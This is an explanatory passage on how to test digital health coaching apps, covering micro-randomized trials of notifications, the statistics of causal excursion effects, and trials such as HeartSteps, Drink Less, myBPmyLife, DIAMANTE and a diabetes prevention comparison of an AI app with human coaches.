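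Designers then choose the probability of sending a message, which determines how many messages people get. HeartSteps' designers wanted two suggestions a day. In a pilot, people missed about one a day because their phone was in a bag or a coat pocket, so the designers raised the number to an average of three by setting the probability at 60% for each of the five daily decision points. Qian and colleagues advise keeping the burden of a trial close to that of the finished product, since people may respond differently to a message when they get many more.

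Finally, the team chooses the proximal outcome and the window for measuring it. For walking suggestions, HeartSteps counted steps over the next 30 minutes. Five or fifteen minutes might have been too short for people to act, while an hour would have included a lot of unrelated walking. For its evening prompts to plan the next day's activity, the app counted all of the next day's steps. Qian and colleagues recommend measuring often so researchers can later check whether a different window would have changed the result.

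### What the trial estimates

Such a trial estimates the causal excursion effect. This is the average difference in the proximal outcome between sending and not sending a message at a decision point, among people available then, given the messages they had already received under the trial's schedule. The "excursion" is a brief departure from that schedule in which only the current message differs, while everything before the decision point remains as chance and the trial's rules determined.

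The effect of a message therefore depends on how often messages are sent. Qian and colleagues compare a schedule that sends a message every other day with one that sends four a day. People on the heavier schedule may have stopped paying attention, so one more message might do almost nothing, although the same text would have worked on someone who rarely gets one. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (Lin and Qian, 2026) points out that the effect does not compare always sending messages with never sending them. A company that quotes an effect for its messages should also state how many messages people were getting.

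### One thousand decision points

In this invented example, a walking app has 1,000 decision points and sends a prompt at 250 of them, chosen at random.

| | Prompt | No prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision points | 250 | 750 | |
| App opened in the next hour | 50 (20%) | 75 (10%) | 2.00 |
| Average steps in the next hour | 303 | 300 | 1.01 |

The prompts doubled app use but raised steps by only 1%, so a team's decision to keep them would probably depend on which of the two it looked at.

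The app-use result is also more certain than the step-count result. Step counts vary widely from hour to hour. With a realistic standard deviation of 700 steps, the standard error of the three-step difference is about 51 steps, so the true effect could easily be a gain or loss of dozens of steps. The standard error of the ten-point difference in app use is only about 2.8 points. The 1,000 decision points are therefore good evidence that the prompts get people to open the app, but almost useless for judging whether they get people to walk.

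To detect a true effect of three steps with 80% probability, the team would need more than two million decision points, although adjusting for each person's recent activity would reduce that number. This is a practical reason why small trials so often report engagement. Even if both effects are real, a company needs far less data to detect an effect on taps than one on walking. A small trial that finds no significant effect on steps therefore hasn't shown that there is none.

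### Weighted and centered least squares

In real data, people differ in how much they walk, and the probability of a message may change from moment to moment. The usual way to handle this is weighted and centered least squares. It finds the baseline prediction and the effect β that make the following sum, taken over all available decision points, as small as possible:

sum of w × [Y − baseline − (A − p) × β]²

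Here Y is the outcome, such as steps in the next half hour. A is 1 if the app sent a message and 0 if it didn't, and p is the probability of sending one. The baseline is a prediction from facts known before the decision point, such as steps in the previous half hour. The weight w is 1 if p is the same everywhere.

In the invented example, p is 0.25. With no other facts to use, the method sets the baseline at 300.75 steps (the average over all 1,000 decision points) and β at 3. It predicts 300.75 + 0.75 × 3 = 303 steps after a prompt and 300.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 300 without one, which matches the table.

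The method's main advantage is that it doesn't need a correct baseline, since nobody can write down a correct formula for how far a person will walk in the next half hour given weeks of their history. Qian and colleagues explain that with enough data, the estimate of β will still come close to the true value as long as the model of the effect is right. A better baseline only makes the estimate more precise. Centering, or subtracting p from A, provides this protection when the probability varies. More familiar methods for repeated measurements can give a wrong answer here because earlier messages may have affected predictors such as recent steps.

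A second invented example shows why the weights are needed. Suppose an app's messages have no effect. The app sends them at 80% of weekend decision points, when people walk 500 steps, and at 20% of weekday decision points, when they walk 200. With equal numbers of weekend and weekday decision points, people average 440 steps after a message and 260 without one, so the messages seem to add 180 steps.

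To correct this, each decision point gets a weight equal to a common reference probability, say 50%, divided by the probability that the app would do what it did. A weekend message gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and a weekday message gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The reference probability also replaces p in the formula. Both weighted averages are then 350 steps, and the apparent effect disappears.

Many learning algorithms are more likely to send a message when they predict that the person will respond. To check such a system, an outsider needs a record of what it sent and the probability it used at each decision. Without those probabilities, an algorithm that only identifies people who are about to go for a walk can look like one that persuades them to walk.

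### HeartSteps and an effect that faded

The first HeartSteps trial, published in 2019, lasted six weeks and gave each participant 210 decision points for walking suggestions and short prompts to move. The analysis covers 37 people. On average, a suggestion increased steps in the next half hour by about 14%, or roughly 35 steps on top of 253. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a 1% decrease to about a 31% increase, so the overall result fell just short of statistical significance.

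The average doesn't show how steeply the effect declined. In Qian and colleagues' analysis, a suggestion raised the step count by 66% on the first day but by only 16% halfway through the trial, a statistically significant decline. According to the same fitted line, the average effect over the first week was about 57%. A company that tested these suggestions for only a week would have advertised a much larger effect than the one that remained halfway through the trial.

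The fitted line reaches zero on about day 29. Extended to the last day of the trial, it implies that suggestions reduced walking by about a fifth that day. This more likely comes from fitting a straight line to a curved decline than from real harm, but the data suggest that little of the benefit was left.

The percentages can also mislead because the analysis uses the logarithm of the step count, with half a step added so that zeros can be included. On this scale, going from 0 steps to 10 counts more than four times as much as going from 300 to 600. A suggestion that gets people out of their chairs for a few seconds could therefore produce a sizable percentage increase with very little walking. Readers should ask for the difference in plain steps too.

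Location may have mattered as well. Walking suggestions increased steps by about 53% when people were at home or at work, but by 5% elsewhere. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.049) and comes from a secondary analysis, but it is still useful for choosing where to send suggestions. The team used location in its next trial.

In other trials, effects have faded less neatly. HCPLive (2024) reports on a trial that sent text messages to people in cardiac rehabilitation and measured their steps in the hour after each message. Among Fitbit users, messages increased steps by 17% in the first 30 days and had no detectable effect after that. Among Apple Watch users, steps rose by 10% in the first 30 days, which was not statistically significant. The messages then had almost no effect until day 120, but increased steps by 6% in the last two months. Novelty wearing off can explain the Fitbit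 result, but it can't easily explain an effect that comes back after four months. People with iPhones got Apple Watches and everyone else got Fitbits, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Drink Less and the ease of getting an app opened

Drink Less is a free app for people in the United Kingdom who want to cut down on alcohol. In *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023) randomized 349 Drink Less users every evening at 8 p.m. for 30 days. Each time, a user had a 30% chance of getting the standard reminder to complete a mood and drinks diary, a 30% chance of getting one of 30 new messages, and a 40% chance of getting nothing. The outcome was whether the user opened the app before 9 p.m.

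People opened the app in that hour on about 13% of evenings with a notification and 3.6% of evenings without one. After adjustment for other factors, a notification made opening the app 3.5 times as likely. The new messages, written to convince people that the app was useful, did about as well as the plain reminder.

The effect was much smaller over 24 hours. People opened the app on about 35% of days with a notification and 28% of days without one, a ratio of about 1.3. The gain fell from about 9 percentage points in the first hour to under 7 over the whole day, so perhaps a quarter of the extra openings in the first hour would have happened later anyway. The 3.5-fold figure is large partly because few people open the app in any given hour without a reminder.

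*To Prompt or Not to Prompt?* (Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues, 2018) reports an even smaller 24-hour effect from the trial with 1,255 app users mentioned earlier. A message from this workplace well-being app made people 3.9% more likely to record their behavior and feelings in it. Everyone had to do this first whenever they opened the app, so recording was nearly the same outcome as opening it. To avoid annoying people, the app considered sending at most one message a day and treated some inactive users as unavailable. This means the result doesn't apply to many of the people a company would most like to win back.

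Bell and colleagues also tested whether notifications keep people using the app for longer. This is hard to test in a micro-randomized trial because everyone gets some notifications, so they added a group of 120 people who got the standard reminder every morning and a group of 97 who got no notifications. If someone didn't use the app for a week or more, the researchers counted them as disengaged from the first day of that gap.

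The median time to disengagement was 11 days with the daily reminder, 11 days in the micro-randomized group and 7 days with no notifications. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.42), but the trial was too small to show whether the four extra days were a real benefit or due to chance. It therefore doesn't establish that notifications get people to open an app without keeping them using it. The researchers had planned for 400 people in each of the two added groups but ended up with less than a third of that in one and about a quarter in the other, because many users declined to take part, downloads fell short of expectations, and another trial was about to begin.

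There are also too few data to tell whether the effect wore off. Bell and colleagues estimated that the 3.5-fold advantage declined by 0.7% a day, but the margin of error runs from a halving over the month to a rise of about 40%.

The trial also can't show whether anyone drank less. The only record of drinking was the app's diary, which the researchers judged too noisy to use because many entries were missing and people sometimes filled in several days at once. Bell and colleagues counted app opens because opening the app gives people a chance to use its advice, but the benefit depends on what people do next.

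### myBPmyLife

A much larger trial, myBPmyLife, measured both app use and behavior. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 287 people with high blood pressure who used the program for up to six months. At each of four daily decision points, the system had a 25% chance of sending a notification, so each person received about one a day. About half of the notifications suggested light activity and half encouraged lower-sodium food. There were 187,517 decision points in total.

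For the activity notifications, people counted as available only if their watch had recorded a heart rate in the previous half hour. This excluded about a fifth of the decision points.

| Type of notification | Outcome | Ratio to no such notification | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Steps in the next hour | 1.01 | 0.98 to 1.04 |
| Diet | Lower-sodium choices logged in the next 24 hours | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
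| Diet | Use of the app in the next hour | 1.96 | 1.81 to 2.10 |
| Diet | Low-sodium searches in the next hour | 2.13 | 1.73 to 2.53 |

Neither behavior changed significantly, but app use rose by 95.5%. The researchers added the app measures after the trial, so those results are exploratory, but effects this large are unlikely to be due to chance. They were largest at the beginning and declined over time but remained statistically significant throughout.

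The step result is much more informative than the disengagement result from Drink Less because its confidence interval is narrow. People averaged 456 steps in the hour after a decision point, so even the interval's upper limit, a 4% increase, is only about 18 steps. With about one activity notification every two days, that is fewer than ten extra steps a day. The trial therefore nearly rules out a useful immediate effect for the average participant.

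People who were less active at the start may be an exception. Activity notifications increased their steps in the next hour by 4%. This finding needs another trial, because Golbus and colleagues tested several subgroups and the lower end of the interval for this estimate is 1.00, which means no effect. Participants overall averaged about 7,400 steps a day before the program began, so many of them may have had little reason to respond.

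The diet result is harder to interpret because it depends on people recording their choices in the app. Some may have bought the low-salt soup without logging it. But a notification that doubles app use should increase logging even if nobody eats differently, and logged choices did not rise. App use was measured over one hour and food choices over 24, so the extra app use may have been a small part of the day's total. The trial provides no evidence that the notifications improved anyone's next few meals, but it can't rule out an improvement that people didn't record.

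An algorithm rewarded for app opens, as in LowSalt4Life 2, would probably score these diet notifications highly and learn to send them when people are most likely to tap.

The full program, which also helped people set goals and showed their progress, did better than its notifications. Golbus and colleagues compared people who had the program with a control group who had a blood pressure monitor and a smartwatch but not the app. They report that after six months, the people with the program walked 489 more steps a day and consumed 285 milligrams less sodium, or about 9% of what they had been consuming at the start.

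Yet the program did not achieve the main trial's goal of lowering systolic blood pressure more than self-monitoring did. *Physical activity and diet just-in-time adaptive intervention to reduce blood pressure*, by Dorsch, Golbus and colleagues, describes that trial. Participants had only mildly raised blood pressure, so there may have been little room to lower it, or the changes in walking and diet may have been too small.

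It remains unclear what produced the changes in walking and sodium. Golbus and colleagues suggest that notifications may have drawn people to the app and that using it led to the changes, or that notifications worked too slowly for the trial to detect. The goals and feedback might also have worked just as well without notifications. The trial can't separate these explanations, because nobody got the app without the notifications. A company with similar results could truthfully advertise that its notifications double engagement and that its program cuts sodium, and many readers would assume that the first causes the second.

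### Effects that these trials miss

A micro-randomized trial can miss a message's lasting effect. Suppose a notification teaches someone which canned soups are high in salt, and they shop differently for the next year. The trial measures the notification's effect only within a set window after it is sent. After that, the person makes better choices at decision points with and without a notification, so comparing the two doesn't show the benefit.

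Longer windows can catch some slow effects. Golbus and colleagues suggest measuring steps over 24 hours and food choices over 48. But a longer window also includes later messages and more unrelated behavior. Lin and Qian's method handles later messages by comparing sending one message and then no more with sending none at all, but stretches without further messages become rare as the window grows. With four decision points a day and a 25% chance of a message at each, the chance of getting no further message is about 42% over one day and about 1 in 2,400 over a week. Measuring effects on illness or weight months later requires other methods, usually comparing groups that follow different programs throughout.

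A short window can also make a message look more effective than it is. As with the HeartSteps reward, a walk that someone only shifted into the window counts as a gain. Qian and colleagues warn that walking less at other times can cancel a message's effect on the result that matters. A team can check for this by comparing the whole day's steps with the steps in the window.

The trial's most serious omission for judging a coach is accumulated burden, because it affects hours with and without a message. In an invented example, people walk 300 steps in a typical hour before they install an app. The app's frequent messages gradually irritate them, so they ignore their exercise plans and walk only 270. Each message still adds three steps in the following hour. The trial compares 273 steps after a message with 270 without one and correctly shows a positive effect, although the messages as a whole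 have reduced walking by about 9%. An effect that shrinks over the weeks can be a warning, but measuring the loss requires a comparison group that gets far fewer messages or none.

Outcomes recorded only inside the app can make a message look more or less effective than it is. Someone might choose low-salt food twice a day but log it only once. If a notification reminds them to log both choices, recorded choices double while their diet stays the same. Someone who no longer needs the app can also look like a failure, as with LowSalt4Life 2's reward. Step counts have a milder form of this problem, since a person has to wear the watch or carry the phone. Golbus and colleagues therefore repeated their step analysis, leaving out decision points after which people had not worn the watch for three hours, and the result hardly changed.

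The best protection is an outcome that the team records the same way whether or not the person uses the app. Walking data could come from a tracker people wear all day, and blood pressure data from a home monitor that sends its readings automatically. Salt intake is harder to measure, but the team could survey a random sample of participants outside the app, at times that don't depend on when notifications went out.

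## Testing whether months of coaching improve health

To test a whole coaching program, researchers randomize people instead of messages. One group gets the coach for months, the other doesn't, and the researchers then compare the two groups' health. This comparison includes effects that build up slowly, such as a new habit or growing irritation with the app. It can also show that a program changes behavior without improving health more than a simpler alternative. The myBPmyLife program, for example, changed walking and salt intake but didn't lower blood pressure more than self-monitoring did.

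### What the trial needs

The comparison group determines what the trial can show. If that group gets nothing, the trial shows whether the whole package helps. If it gets the same watch and scale without the coach, the trial shows what the coaching adds. To test how well the algorithm chooses messages, researchers have to give some people the same messages in random order.

The trial also has to run long enough for the novelty of the coaching to wear off. PEARL's advantage over no messages was smaller in its second month, though that drop could be due to chance. People who lose weight often regain it, so a result at 12 months is more useful than one at three, and a result some months after the coaching stops is more useful still.

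As in tests of single messages, researchers should measure the outcome outside the app and in the same way in both groups.

Researchers should then analyze everyone they randomized, whether or not each person used the coach. Suppose 100 people get a useless coach and 100 get none. In each group, 40 determined people lose 5 kilograms on their own and 60 lose nothing, so both groups lose an average of 2 kilograms. If 50 of the 60 people in the coached group who lose nothing delete the coach, the remaining 50 users lose an average of 4 kilograms. Analyzing only those users would make the coach appear to double weight loss. To avoid this, the researchers have to find and weigh the people who deleted the coach, which takes money and persistence.

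Ideally, a trial would measure whether people become ill, but illness develops slowly and is fairly rare. If 10% of people without a coach would develop diabetes during a trial, and coaching cut that to 7%, researchers would need about 1,350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most coaching trials are far smaller, so they measure something that changes faster.

### When steps or weight can stand in for illness

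A surrogate endpoint is an outcome that researchers measure in a trial in place of illness. It works if the treatment prevents illness by changing the surrogate and has no other important effect on the illness. A strong correlation between the surrogate and the illness isn't enough, because a treatment can change the surrogate in a way that also causes harm.

People with diabetes tend to have fewer complications when their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past two to three months, is lower. The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering HbA1c intensively would improve health. It randomized 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease to intensive or standard treatment. HbA1c fell to about 6.4% with intensive treatment and 7.5% with standard treatment, but 257 people died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group. The researchers stopped the intensive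 treatment early in 2008. This doesn't make it dangerous to lower blood sugar by walking, but it does mean that a lower HbA1c isn't enough to show that the method used to lower it is safe.

Weight loss through diet and exercise is a fairly good stand-in for lower diabetes risk. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) cites the original Diabetes Prevention Program, a large US trial whose lifestyle program made people 58% less likely to develop type 2 diabetes. In a later analysis of that trial, *Effect of Weight Loss With Lifestyle Intervention on Risk of Diabetes* (2006), Hamman, Wing and colleagues linked each kilogram lost to a 16% lower risk.

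That evidence doesn't cover every illness or every way of losing weight. Participants in the Look AHEAD trial lost weight but didn't have fewer heart attacks and strokes. A smoker who quits with a coach's help may gain four kilograms and still be much healthier. Someone on a crash diet loses muscle along with fat.

Steps are a weaker stand-in for health because most of the evidence that they prevent illness comes from observing people who chose how much to walk. In Finkelstein and colleagues' study, cash payments raised activity but didn't improve weight or blood pressure. A coach can also raise steps without adding exercise, for example if a swimmer stops swimming to reach a step goal. An increase in steps is more convincing if fitness, blood pressure or blood sugar also improves.

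### An automated diabetes prevention program

Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, ran a trial close to the one described above. They randomized 368 adults with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the diabetes range) and overweight or obesity. Half were referred to Sweetch, an app that came with a digital scale, and half to a remote program led by human coaches. Both programs lasted 12 months, and the researchers did not encourage participants to use them.

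Sweetch sends notifications about activity, weight and food. According to *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (2026), it uses weight, logged meals, location, phone motion and the user's calendar, and its learning algorithm assigns "rewards or penalties based on user behavior". That description is too vague to show which behaviors the algorithm rewards or penalizes. But the trial collected outcome data separately from the app. Research staff measured weight and HbA1c, and participants wore a wrist monitor for one week each month.

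A participant succeeded by keeping HbA1c below 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes, and meeting at least one of these targets by month 12: losing 5% of their weight, losing 4% while doing 150 minutes of activity a week, or lowering HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points. The table adds results for some of these components from the review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*. The last row covers only the 130 people in each group whose starting HbA1c was in the prediabetes range.

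| Result | AI-led program | Human-led program |
|---|---|---|
| Started the program | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed it | 63.9% | 50.3% |
| Met the combined health target | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points | 26.9% | 26.9% |

The trial was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by more than a set margin. The margin was 15 percentage points, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to stay within it. That lower end was about 8 points below the estimate, so the app could have passed with a success rate of about 25%, compared with 32% for the human coaches. The app's actual success rate was 0.2 points lower than the coaches', and the confidence interval makes a shortfall of more than 8.2 points unlikely.

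People were much more likely to start and complete the program with the app than with human coaches, but the health results were similar. Satisfaction might have favored the human coaches, since EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* reports lower satisfaction with AI coaching. A purchaser could therefore have chosen the app for its completion rate or the human coaches for satisfaction, even though the health results favored neither.

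Because no group went without a program, the trial can't show how many people would have met the target without one. The HbA1c part of the target is easy to meet by chance. If the difference between two readings from the same person has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, about 16% of people with no real change will show a drop of at least 0.2 points. The researchers also chose people because their blood sugar was high, and some of those readings would have come down without help.

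The Alive-PD trial suggests that a comparison group matters. It randomized people with prediabetes to usual care or to an automated program of emails, web pages and phone messages. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* reports that after six months HbA1c had fallen by 0.26 points with the program and by 0.18 points with usual care. The program helped, and it also reduced weight and waist size more than usual care did. But the usual-care group's HbA1c still fell by almost 0.2 points without a coach.

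The diabetes prevention trial is therefore good evidence that referring people to this app works about as well as referring them to these human coaches. The case that either referral is better than none rests partly on the success of the original program, which was more intensive than a remote referral that half the people didn't complete.

It is also unclear how much the algorithm contributed. Of 128 app users who answered a survey, half agreed that the digital scale helped them reach their goals, but only 29% agreed that the notifications did. People can misjudge what helped them, so this doesn't prove that the notifications were useless. Sweetch's maker could also update the app during the trial, so the result can't be attributed to any single version.

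The same difficulty affects a trial of 225 adults with prediabetes described in *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*. One group followed a diet personalized by an algorithm that predicted how meals would affect each person's blood sugar. After six months, their HbA1c had fallen by 0.16 points, compared with 0.08 for the group on a Mediterranean diet. But the personalized program also included a glucose sensor linked to an app, and people who see their blood sugar rise after a bowl of rice may change what they eat even without an algorithm.

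### DIAMANTE and walking

In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) report DIAMANTE, a 24-week trial of 195 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, many of them recruited from public clinics in San Francisco. One group got only a weekly question about mood. The other two also got daily texts about walking, chosen at random for one group and by a contextual bandit algorithm for the other. Participants' own phones counted their steps.

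The abstract reports that daily steps rose by 19% in the bandit group, 1.6% in the random group and 3.9% in the control group. The underlying levels are less impressive. This table calculates them from the paper's fitted lines:

| Group | Steps a day at the start | Increase over 168 days | Steps a day at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3,480 | 136 | 3,616 |
| Random | 3,698 | 59 | 3,757 |
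| Bandit | 3,197 | 606 | 3,803 |

The bandit group ended only 46 steps ahead of the random group and 187 ahead of the control group. By chance, it had started lower, averaging 2,277 steps on the first day while the other two groups averaged about 3,500 and 3,700. A group that starts low by chance tends to rise. The faster increase could still reflect a real effect, but it is weak evidence that the algorithm left people walking more than the alternatives would have.

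The stated precision is also doubtful. The statistical model allowed each person a different starting level but assumed one rate of change for everyone in a group. People's walking surely changes at different rates, and ignoring this usually makes the estimated trend look more precise than it is. Among people recruited online, who made up most of the sample, the rates of change didn't differ significantly between groups.

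The bandit also sent more messages than random selection did. It sent no motivational message on 9% of occasions, compared with 24% for random selection. The bandit group might have walked more because the algorithm selected messages well, or because it sent more of them.

A phone counts steps only when its owner carries it. A text reporting yesterday's total may remind someone to take the phone to the kitchen, which raises the count even if they walk no more than before. The participants had diabetes and symptoms of depression, but the paper reports no effect on either.

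### REINFORCE and pills

Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, tested a different proxy in 60 people with type 2 diabetes and an HbA1c of at least 7.5%. Everyone got pill bottles with electronic caps that recorded the time of each opening. For six months, 29 of them also received a daily text message. A contextual bandit chose which features to include in each text, such as a mention of loved ones or a count of recent days on which the person had taken their pills.

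The algorithm's reward was the fraction of the day's doses that the bottles recorded, and the trial's main outcome was the average of that fraction. The trial is therefore a fair test of whether the algorithm can raise its reward, but not an independent check on whether that reward was a good one.

Recorded adherence averaged 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting for differences between the groups raised the estimate to 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). That doubling is a reason for caution in a trial this small, especially because adherence varied much more between people than the researchers had planned for. The analysis included all 60 participants, which is a strength.

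Adherence is probably a better stand-in than steps here, since trials have shown that diabetes pills lower blood sugar. But a patient with the wrong prescription could score 100% on the reward while taking a pill that no longer controls their diabetes. The texts had no significant effect on people whose HbA1c was 9% or higher, and Lauffenburger and colleagues suggest that such patients may need stronger treatment as well as better adherence.

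The paper reports no health outcome. Lauffenburger and colleagues cite an earlier trial of 27 people with type 2 diabetes, split into three groups, in which texts chosen by reinforcement learning led to more activity and lower HbA1c than weekly texts that weren't personalized. That result is encouraging, but the trial was too small to establish much. REINFORCE had no group with generic texts, so it can't isolate the effect of personalization.

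### When a wearable made a program less effective

The IDEA trial is a reason not to assume that more data helps. Jakicic, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of wearable technology combined with a lifestyle intervention*, studied weight loss in young adults over two years. The trial enrolled 471 people aged 18 to 35, all overweight or obese, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Wearable Technology Combined With Lifestyle Intervention for Long-Term Weight Loss* (2016). Everyone began with a low-calorie diet, more exercise and group counseling.

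After six months, everyone also got phone counseling, text prompts and a website. One group then recorded its diet and activity on the website, while the other wore an activity tracker with its own web interface.

*Exercise in Obesity* reports that at 24 months, the group without the wearable had lost 5.9 kilograms and the group with it had lost 3.5. Both groups had become more active, and *Guideline-Based Digital Exercise Interventions for Reducing Body Weight and Fat* lists no significant difference in activity between them. An app team that tracked only exercise would have missed the difference in weight loss.

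Nobody knows why the wearable group lost less weight. They may have eaten more after seeing how much energy they had burned, or paid less attention to food once a device was tracking their exercise. Recording activity by hand may also have kept the other group more involved.

PEDro, a database that rates trials of physiotherapy and exercise, gave the IDEA trial 5 out of 10, marking it down for incomplete follow-up and for not analyzing all participants in their assigned groups. The device was a tracker from the early 2010s, not a coaching agent. The review *Effectiveness of Wearable Trackers on Physical Activity in Healthy Adults* pooled four trials that reported weight and found no significant effect in either direction, though with a wide margin of error. IDEA therefore doesn't show that wearables generally hinder weight loss, but it does show why a company should test its program with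 and without a new feature, even when the feature seems certain to help.

### Trials of language-model coaches

None of these trials tested a language-model coach. Sweetch's notifications come from a learning algorithm, and DIAMANTE and REINFORCE chose among messages that people had written in advance. Their results aren't evidence that a coach that writes its own messages would work, even if companies market both as "AI".

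None of the four studies of language-model coaches described earlier measured whether months of coaching improved blood pressure, blood sugar or any illness. *Bloom* and the WHOOP Coach study lasted four weeks or less, and in the two Google studies, people judged conversations and written plans.

That leaves the health effect of such coaches unknown. A team could repeat the diabetes prevention trial with a language-model coach in place of Sweetch and add a third group that gets only the scale.

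### When people stop wearing the device

Any trial that takes its outcome from a wearable has to deal with people who take it off. Suppose a coach has 1,000 users, of whom half walk 4,000 steps a day and half walk 8,000. The mean is 6,000. Then 200 of the less active users put the device in a drawer, and everyone goes on walking exactly as before. The recorded mean is now

(300 × 4,000 + 500 × 8,000) / 800 = 6,500

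The coach appears to have added 500 steps a day, more than twice the advantage PEARL had over no messages in its second month. If the company instead counts each unworn device as zero steps, the mean falls to 5,200 and the coach appears to have done harm.

A randomized comparison group removes this error only if the same kinds of people stop wearing the device in both groups. A coach can easily change who stops, since scolding inactive users until they quit raises its recorded average and persuading them to keep the watch on lowers it. In DIAMANTE, step data were missing for an average of 26 days in the control group, 20 in the random group and 14 in the bandit group. The missing days came from problems such as a closed app, and it is hard to say which way they biased the result.

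The first remedy is to compare each person with their own past. This correctly shows no change among the 800 people who still wear the device. But if the 200 who quit also became discouraged and now walk 3,000 steps, the true mean across all 1,000 people has dropped to 5,800. The comparison doesn't detect this drop because it includes only people who still wear the device.

Researchers can also give more weight to the people who resemble those who left. Here, 300 of the 500 less active users remain, so each counts as 500/300, or 1.67 people. The weighted mean is 6,000 steps, which is right if the people who quit walk as much as the less active people who stayed. If those who quit now walk only 3,000 steps, the weighted mean is 200 steps too high. Filling in the missing values from earlier data relies on a similar assumption. Zhao notes that missing responses can be a sign of disengagement,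 and the assumption is least safe for people who have disengaged.

No one can tell from the data what the missing people did, so a careful team reports how the result changes under more pessimistic assumptions about them. It might assume that everyone who stopped wearing the device walked 500 fewer steps than similar people who kept it on, then 1,000 fewer, increasing the gap until the coach's advantage disappears. If the gap has to be implausibly large, missing data probably don't explain the advantage.

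Collecting the missing data is better. The diabetes prevention trial gave everyone a separate monitor for one week a month, which is easier to tolerate than wearing one all year. But people may walk more in a week when they know someone is measuring, and some won't wear the monitor at all. Blood tests and weighing by staff don't require a monitor, but people still have to turn up. Medical records can cover even those who don't, but diagnoses are informative only if the trial is large enough.

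### The later effect of a single prompt

A whole-program trial can show that a coach helped without showing which prompts did it. A newer method uses micro-randomized trials to estimate how each prompt affects an outcome at the end. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, defines the effect of a prompt at decision point t as

average final outcome if the system sends at t − average final outcome if it doesn't

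The trial's usual random schedule applies at every other decision point, before and after t. The definition therefore includes the prompt's later effects. If a prompt makes someone switch off notifications for a month, the definition includes that loss, but a comparison of steps in the next half hour would miss it.

To estimate the effect, researchers treat each decision point as a small trial with the same final outcome. They compare people who happened to get a prompt at that point with people who didn't, correct for the probability of sending, and average over the decision points. As with the short-term method, an inaccurate prediction of the outcome makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it in large samples.

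Qian applied this to the first HeartSteps trial, asking how suggestions in the first five weeks affected average daily steps in the sixth. One suggestion added an estimated 69 steps a day, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 107 to a gain of 245, so the trial detected no effect. Early suggestions seemed to have larger effects. The estimate for the first was 344 steps, and it fell by 3.4 with each later decision point, reaching zero after about three weeks. Qian emphasizes this pattern, but the intervals for both estimates include zero, so the pattern is worth testing further but is not yet established.

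The intervals are wide because HeartSteps had only 37 people, and each person has one final outcome. The study recorded thousands of half-hour step counts, but more decision points can't make up for having so few final outcomes. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many people. The effect of one prompt on blood pressure six months later would probably be so small that detecting it would take far more people than that.

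Researchers also need the probability of sending a prompt at every decision point, a record of when each person was eligible for one, and the final outcome even for people who quit. That outcome has to measure health, and a step count measures only activity, whether it covers week six or the half hour after a prompt.

The effect of one more prompt also differs from the effect of the whole program. In an invented case based on one of Qian's formulas, each prompt adds 10 steps to the final daily average, but each pair of consecutive prompts subtracts 8. If the system sends prompts at a quarter of decision points, one more prompt adds 10 − 2 × 8 × 0.25 = 6 steps. At three-quarters, one more prompt subtracts 2 steps, which means only that the system is sending too many. That schedule still beats sending nothing by about 3 steps per decision point (10 × 0.75 − 8 × 0.75²).

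### Choosing a rule for the final outcome

Researchers can also use data like these to look for the rule that would have produced the best final outcome. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) considers rules that turn a person's current state, such as stress or recent activity, into a probability of sending a prompt. The method estimates what the average final outcome would have been if everyone had followed each candidate rule, then picks the rule with the best estimate. This is off-policy evaluation using the final outcome instead of a sum of short-term rewards, so researchers don't have to decide how much next week's rewards count relative to today's.

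The estimate gives more weight to people whose prompts happened to resemble what the candidate rule would have sent. At each decision point, the weight is the rule's probability of taking the action the system took, divided by the trial's probability of taking it. The method multiplies these ratios over the whole trial, which causes problems.

Suppose a ten-day trial has 60 decision points with a 50% chance of a prompt at each, and the candidate rule would send a prompt 60% of the time. The ratio is 1.2 whenever the system sent a prompt and 0.8 whenever it didn't. A person who got 36 prompts has a weight of about 3.3, and a person who got 24 has a weight of about 0.03. The first person counts 130 times as much as the second, even though the rule differs only slightly from the trial's schedule. With a longer trial, such as six months, or a rule that differs more from the schedule, a handful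 of people could determine the result.

The proposed remedy keeps early decisions close to the trial's schedule and gradually shifts to the candidate rule. This makes the estimate less variable, but it evaluates a somewhat different rule from the one the researchers wanted. The method uses the data to set the amount of blending, and large samples need less. In small samples, the evaluated rule differs from the intended one mostly in the early prompts, which may matter most, according to tentative evidence from HeartSteps.

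The method needs each person's final outcome, their state at each decision point, and a real chance of both sending and not sending a prompt in every situation the rule covers. Researchers running a micro-randomized trial know those chances because they set them. A company that sent every inactive user a prompt every morning has no data on what happens to such users without one, and can't calculate it from the data it has.

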